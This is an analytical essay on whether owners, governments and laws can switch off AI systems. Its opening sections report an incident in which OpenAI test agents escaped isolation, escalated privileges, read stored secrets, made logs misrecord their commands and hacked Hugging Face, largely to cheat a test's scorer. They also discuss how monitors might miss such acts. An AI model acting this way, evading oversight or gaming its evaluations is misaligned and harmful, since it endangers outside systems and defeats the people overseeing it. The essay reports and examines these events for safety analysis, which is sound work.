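An owner can disable its own AI system far more easily than a foreign government could sabotage it, and OpenAI had reason to do so in July 2026. During tests of hacking ability, hundreds of its AI agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI shut down the model that drove most of the attack, but only after its staff had twice let the tests continue. That model was a research prototype with no customers, and OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that had also taken part.

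### From the first warning to the shutdown

OpenAI described the events in a technical report released on 26 August 2026. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in the company's shared store of software packages, although they were supposed to work alone. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of this, along with internet access that the agents should not have had, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not learn how much it mattered.

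On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They saw that agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. They had not discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights over the store the day before. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and OpenAI does not give their reasons.

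The agents used the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. The responders who examined it the next day found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the store, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the first minutes of 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. The response to the crash was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because responders knew by then that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own systems. They seem to have treated the problem as a software flaw to repair rather than a reason to keep the agents switched off.

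The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July without OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data.

An attack on OpenAI itself finally led the company to stop the tests. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity linked to the store. Over the next five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained full control of a research cluster. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, connected the two incidents, and blocked the test from running anywhere in the company.

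Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had ended every job involving its model family and locked the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. Ten days passed between the alert and the shutdown of the last known copy, even though the company controlled all the research systems the models ran on. OpenAI apparently had no quick way to find every copy in use. It is now building a tool to find and halt tests throughout the company by type of agent or task.

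OpenAI moved the model's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It did not delete the model, so it could start it again.

Little in this sequence looks like a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's staff appear to have continued the tests because they underestimated the danger, not because rivals were pressing ahead, and nobody had combined what different teams had seen since May. Stopping a single test run would also have done the company very little harm. But OpenAI wrote this account, and it would be unlikely to volunteer that it had kept going because it was in a hurry.

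### The wider pause

OpenAI also paused work on other models. According to its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume.

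The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI had found that some of the prototype's training rewarded it for getting around the limits of its tasks, which probably made it more likely to do the same in July. The post gives no dates for the pause, but it was over by 18 August.

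The incident was only one of the reasons for the shutdown. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but on 19 July another unreleased model from the same family had used keys left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator rights over the software store.

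OpenAI set conditions for restarting. Jobs that run model-written code need stronger isolation, so that a breach at one point does not open a path to the internet. Automated monitoring must cover all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Work on Astra has to meet the strictest security standard, and safety research jobs move to the new systems first. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so it will keep costing money long after the pause.

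OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August while the company looked for more evidence of good behaviour in smaller runs, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company gave no date for starting it. OpenAI has since released Astra.

Customers would have noticed little of the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products continued throughout. OpenAI spoke of "great cost" but gave no figure. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

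Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not pause. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Meta reported a similar incident in the weeks after the attack, but there is no sign that it paused either.

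OpenAI therefore stopped first, though only briefly and partially, while both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The prisoner's dilemma would predict that a company in this position would keep going. One explanation is that the pause was too short to weaken OpenAI's competitive position much. Another comes from Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, who told Axios that more researchers would have left the company without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. If continuing to train would have driven away the people OpenAI needed to compete, stopping may have harmed its position less than continuing, even though Anthropic had not stopped.

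Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She thinks pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because a company has to, rather than waiting for a fixed period. OpenAI's conditions for its largest run follow this approach, but the company itself decides when it has met them.

### The prototype, the product and GPT-4o

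OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Only a small number of its researchers used the model, and the company never meant to sell it. When OpenAI locked it away, the company lost some research time but no revenue.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on the prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data to a public page.

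OpenAI says that the incident did not affect the availability of its products, and the researchers described Sol as publicly deployed when they published their findings in late August. The company had a reasonable argument for leaving Sol available, because the agents in the tests ran without the filters and standing instructions that come with the commercial version. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal set-up and found that the tendency to attack other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI ran this experiment itself and designed it after the incident. Sol's buyers also had to rely on the safeguards, whereas shutting down the prototype removed the danger without relying on any.

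OpenAI shut down the prototype, which had no customers, but not the commercial model, which did. The prototype was also far more involved in the attack, and this alone could explain the difference. A commercial model that had led an attack by itself would be a better test of whether having customers protects a model from shutdown.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o the year before gives some idea of what such a decision would involve. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o off the menu. Many users were attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and protested loudly. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within the week. OpenAI didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026, when very few people still chose it.

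OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it thought the model was dangerous, so it gave up little by restoring it. It might have resisted the same protests if the model had just broken into another company. Even so, the reversal shows how quickly customers can make it hard to keep a model withdrawn, whereas the prototype had no users to object.

| Model | Customers | Part in the attack on Hugging Face | What OpenAI did |
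|---|---|---|---|
| Research prototype | None | About 95% of the agents | Ended all runs and locked the weights |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | About 5% of the agents | Kept it available; monitored its training and tests more closely |
| Astra | None at the time | None | Delayed its release; paused some training and tests |
| GPT-4o (2025) | The public | None | Removed it from ChatGPT, then restored it within days |

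### Earlier predictions about switching off

People have long assumed they could switch off a dangerous machine. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing mentioned keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, warned in 1960 that a machine might act so fast that its operators would not know enough to intervene until it had finished.

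Later researchers asked whether a company would want to use the switch. *Catching AIs red-handed*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered it plausible that developers would stop using a model after catching it trying to escape. In another Redwood piece, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the organisation, wrote that companies with strong evidence of escape attempts "won't necessarily stop deploying" the model.

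Wiener's warning describes the attack on Hugging Face well. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to controlling several clusters of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, six days before OpenAI began stopping the runs, so OpenAI's shutdown played no part in ending the attack. The shutdown did stop the runs, and OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to keep themselves running.

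OpenAI's treatment of the prototype fits the more hopeful prediction from Redwood Research. Its treatment of Sol is closer to what Shlegeris expected, but the match is loose because he was writing about models that secretly work against their developers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Many of their tasks were impossible, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the automated scorer. A company could more easily convince itself that it had fixed this kind of behaviour than that it had removed a model's hidden aims. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a profitable model that it believed was plotting against it.

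### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

In August OpenAI changed the rule for deciding whether to stop a run. Automated monitors now check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to bypass security. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

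The run continued on 27 June because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, but the new rule allows a run with a severe alert to continue only if somebody can show that continuing is safe.

A rough calculation supports the change. Suppose a needless pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and lost time, and a real incident costs $4 million, the low end of the estimates for OpenAI's investigation. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 2.5%. At $15 million per incident, the threshold falls below 0.7%. Counting the harm to Hugging Face and the delays to OpenAI's research would lower the threshold further. The responders in June already knew that agents were misusing the network, so by this reckoning they should have stopped the run.

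The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. If responders had treated the 12:03 alert as severe and paused the runs by 12:33, they would have stopped the agents two hours before the agents read the company's secrets. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That claim is based on tests using records of the incident, run after researchers had improved the monitors with the same incident in mind, so the monitors may do less well against a different kind of attack.

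The monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they studied had made the computer log one command while it ran another. These were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which often described their intentions openly. A model that had learned to leave its intentions out of that reasoning would be much harder to monitor.

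People at OpenAI still decide whether to pause, and the company only "expects" them to do so. Responders may hesitate to stop an expensive run late at night because of an unclear alert. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page, and its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. That would remove the hesitation but cause more false alarms. The rule covers particular activities, mostly in research, and does not require OpenAI to withdraw a model from sale.

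### What outsiders could check

OpenAI came under pressure to explain itself within days of the disclosure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes the company's promise to conduct a thorough review with outside advisers and publish a report at the end. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million worth of computing to build defences.

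OpenAI let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

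Their work had considerable limits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. They could not question the prototype because OpenAI had already locked it. To get through the records in time, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberate deception in its analysis.

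OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say that they noted anything important it removed. They also acknowledge that their judgement in drafting and editing was affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out the narrow window given to the investigators and gaps in OpenAI's own report. The company did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents, which would help to explain why they misbehaved, and its technical report had much less raw evidence than Hugging Face's. No outsider examined OpenAI's decisions to continue on 27 June and 7 July, or confirmed that it had found and locked every copy of the prototype, and this gap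 is more serious for judging how the company uses its off switch.

Public authorities may be able to question OpenAI, and unlike the investigators, they do not need its agreement on which dates and decisions to examine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week the company released its report, and that other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents.

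## Governments that barred AI systems they saw as a threat

A government can also ban an AI system that it does not own, either in its own offices or across the whole country. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did this to Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Italy forced ChatGPT offline for four weeks in 2023 and acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. The governments objected to a supplier's contract terms, its handling of personal data or its links to a foreign state. All of these systems were still under their operators' control, so the cases can show whether a government will give up a useful system, but not what it would do about one that nobody controlled.

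### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and attack it without a human decision.

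In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

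The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful uses to permit. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that a supplier the armed forces depend on creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable worry, because a commander needs to know before an operation begins whether a tool will work.

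On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that would shut it out of military work. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case in California, pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second as essential. The two threats are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon wanted Claude very much, but only on its own terms.

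Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

### Was the danger Claude or its maker?

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a recent operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses media reports in the court record to identify that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the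 designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Anthropic then gave the California court evidence that it could not do what Michael feared, and the government did not rebut it. Once Claude is installed on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The model changes only when the Pentagon installs a new version, which it tests first. The government's lawyers backed away from the claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque workings. Their case now rested on whether Anthropic could be trusted, since they argued that it could quietly train its own moral judgements into a future version, whatever its contract said.

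This argument was more successful in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington where Anthropic had brought a second case. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas doubted at a hearing in May that the current version mattered much, since AI would be totally different in three months. He later wrote in the court's opinion that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

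The argument about future versions has merit. Anthropic does train Claude to follow a written set of principles, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Tests might also miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances on a battlefield. But every AI company shapes its models through training, so the argument justifies singling out Anthropic only if Anthropic is less trustworthy than its rivals.

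The government's other actions suggest that it was more worried about Anthropic than about its model, and perhaps not very worried about either. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A contract would not have removed the danger if Anthropic could still sabotage a future version. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

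Government lawyers also told the California court that contractors could still use Claude to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They added that the Pentagon could forbid this separately. An official who seriously expected sabotage would probably have banned this use first, because hidden flaws in military software could do great harm.

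### Six months to remove a useful system

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost immediately. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewalls against it. The Pentagon's chief information officer set a longer deadline, ordering every part of the department in early March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

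The Pentagon had built Claude into several systems. One was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence, according to a BBC story cited in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The United States was at war with Iran that spring, and the military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in the conflict. Anthropic told the appeals court that the government was contradicting itself by requiring Claude for up to six more months while barring contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

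Suppose Claude was worth 100 units a month to the Pentagon and a replacement would take six months to install. Removing Claude immediately would have lost 600 units, so delaying its removal made sense only if the expected harm from keeping it was below 100 units a month. Officials may have thought the danger was small, or that it lay in future versions and an installed copy was safe to keep for a while. The second explanation fits what the government later argued in court, but not Michael's memo. If Anthropic could have disabled Claude during an operation, the months after the government publicly denounced the company would have been an especially bad time to rely on it.

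The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the classified work was nearly ready to move. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about a month after its deadline.

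Dependence on Claude therefore delayed the cut-off by about seven months but did not prevent it. This is fairly quick for such a large organisation, though the Pentagon had used Claude for only about two years, and the delay might have been longer if the model had been more widely used. More importantly, the Pentagon never had to do without AI. It replaced Claude with other frontier models of broadly similar ability, so it lost little ground to its rival, China, unlike a side that stops alone in the earlier payoff table. If it had decided that all frontier models were dangerous, it would have had no alternative supplier, and the months of work on Maven suggest that stopping would have been much harder.

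Anthropic bore most of the loss. More than 100 business customers contacted it with doubts about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. It had kept restrictions that other suppliers were willing to drop, and those suppliers replaced it. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this outcome for a company that holds back alone, although in this case the government, as a customer, imposed the penalty rather than the market.

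### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. The law at issue in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Washington case concerns a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt or deny its use.

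On 27 August Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Michael's memo said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the record did not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Lin also found that the government should have heard from the company before acting and that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk. She had suspended the measures in March but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

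The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war, as MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, only that a supplier manipulates how its product works, and that Anthropic does this openly. The majority also held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety. It allowed him to make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude separately.

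Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand because they rest on different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with the California court's reading of the narrower one. But the two courts' accounts of the government's motive are hard to reconcile. Lin's account explains why officials did far more than choose another supplier. Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Amodei had argued publicly for AI safety for years, and the appeals court's account explains why the government acted only when he refused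 its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

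If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can more easily cut off an AI supplier, because it need not show that the supplier means harm. The ruling may also discourage suppliers from keeping the ability to restrain their own models. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A company that could stop a dangerous model inside a customer's systems would be safer in one respect, but an army that relies on the model would see that ability as a threat.

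### Italy and ChatGPT

Governments have acted more often where they had less to lose. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train ChatGPT, and no check on users' ages. A fault on 20 March had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. The Garante published a list of conditions in April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

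No other country in the European Union blocked ChatGPT. Spain opened an investigation, France looked into complaints, and the union's data protection authorities set up a joint task force. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, called the Garante's decision disproportionate.

Italy's block on ChatGPT briefly disrupted some people's work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools that get around internet blocks. Output may therefore have recovered more because people could easily evade the block than because they had little need for ChatGPT.

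Italy's position resembled that of the volunteer in Diekmann's game. Italian users lost the service for four weeks, while people elsewhere in Europe kept it and also got the new objection form. OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway, since other regulators were asking similar questions, but the block gave it a reason to make them within a month. The Garante had an easier task than a government facing a dangerous model, because it wanted changes that OpenAI could make cheaply, and it could lift the order as soon as it got them.

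### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's app stores.

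This time other governments acted within days, but most of them barred DeepSeek only from official devices or systems.

| Government | Date in 2025 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Navy) | 24 January | Told personnel not to use DeepSeek |
| Italy | 30 January | Ordered a stop to the processing of users' data |
| Texas | 31 January | Banned it from state government devices |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Told government agencies not to use it |
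| Australia | 4 February | Banned it from federal government systems and devices |
| South Korea | 15 February | Suspended new downloads until 28 April |

These governments were probably reacting separately to DeepSeek's sudden success rather than following Italy. The US Navy acted first, and most of the others cited national security or the risk of data reaching the Chinese state, whereas Italy's Garante was enforcing privacy law. South Korea came closest to Italy's 2023 approach, since its privacy regulator allowed downloads again after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

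None of these measures could switch DeepSeek off, because the company had published the weights of its main models and others could run copies without contacting its servers. A private copy need not send data to China, which removes the regulators' main objection. But blocking the app would not have removed a danger that came from the model's own capabilities.

The device bans also caused the governments little disruption. Few officials could have come to rely on a chatbot that had been famous for less than a month, and those who wanted one could use an American product instead. The Pentagon, by contrast, had used Claude for two years and spent seven months removing it. A government that wants to give up an AI system with little disruption would have to decide before its staff have built their work around it, when the government also knows least about the danger.

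## Emergency shutdown powers and exercises

Italy and the Pentagon barred AI systems that still obeyed their operators. If a system escaped human control, a government might have only hours to act. It would need the means to order a shutdown and officials willing to use them. Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have a law written for such an emergency, although the European Union can require a company to withdraw a model from sale. In exercises, officials and experts have generally wanted to shut something down but doubted their governments could. At first, they also did not know who was attacking them.

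### California's full-shutdown clause

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer's models.

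The developer would have decided when to use the switch. It would also have decided what evidence was enough, because its own written safety plan would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but the attorney general could have stopped a model against a developer's will only by suing and persuading a judge that the developer had broken the law. If the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing could also have faced a penalty of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for a later violation.

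Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. This was sensible, since a hospital or power company might rely on the model. But it would also have given a reluctant company a respectable reason to delay a shutdown, and that reason would have grown stronger as more customers came to depend on the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of use and could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention the shutdown clause, so the veto is weak evidence that he opposed off switches.

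### What the laws in force allow

California's next major AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not let the state order a shutdown. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An amendment by a California State Assembly committee would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident, but not to have that ability. Legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, according to a later Assembly analysis, so officials depend largely on what developers tell them.

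Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. The Commission would normally investigate first, and its order would apply only to the European market.

The Commission has powers to halt AI systems already in use, and Italy used privacy law to force ChatGPT offline. The claim by a lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* that no government can legally halt a frontier system once it is in use is therefore too strong. But the laws behind these powers mainly govern products that companies offer to the public, and the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face was not a public product.

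Governments could also try to use older emergency laws to shut down AI systems. An American president can close communications facilities in a war or under the threat of one, and British ministers can make temporary regulations in a national emergency. Lawyers might argue that either power extends to data centres. Neither law requires operators to prepare for such an order, so officials might have the authority to stop a system but no quick way to do it.

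### Britain's proposed last-resort power

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let the British government make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in it, a decision that SB 1047 left to companies. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had support from 11 other MPs of several parties and from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

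The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could be to critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister could act first but would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. The data centre's operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills.

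In a Commons debate on 2 June 2026, Sobel complained that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre". He said his amendment would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and cases where there was enough evidence that things would go wrong (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). The amendment's wording does not clearly achieve this, because it requires an existing compromise caused by an AI system that is available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. It would probably not cover a dangerous model still in its developer's laboratory.

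Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September (ITPro, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government refused, and the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

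This is a good argument against blocking a model that runs abroad, since British users would lose the service and the danger would remain. It is less convincing for a system attacking from a data centre in Britain, because only British authorities could order the operator to switch it off. If every medium-sized country reasoned as Britain did, only the United States and China might acquire shutdown powers, and they have the most to lose by using them.

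In October the government proposed its own amendment to help it investigate AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says a new clause in the same bill would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Such inspections could supply some of the evidence a minister would need before ordering a shutdown.

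### Licensed chips and shutdown drills

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that withholding the licence would cut off the computing power an AI system needs. Versions of the technology exist, but according to the proposal, engineers would need to make them much harder to circumvent. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of those chips.

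If licences expired regularly, a chip would stop unless somebody renewed its licence, so a hesitant government could end a run by doing nothing. With 30-day licences, a chip would keep working for an average of 15 days after officials decided not to renew. One-day licences would cut the average to 12 hours, but a day-long fault at the licensing office could then stop every chip, including those running hospital systems. Whoever issued the licences could also switch off a rival country's AI industry, which gives that country a strong reason to refuse the chips. Governments might use similar technology to check compliance with a treaty.

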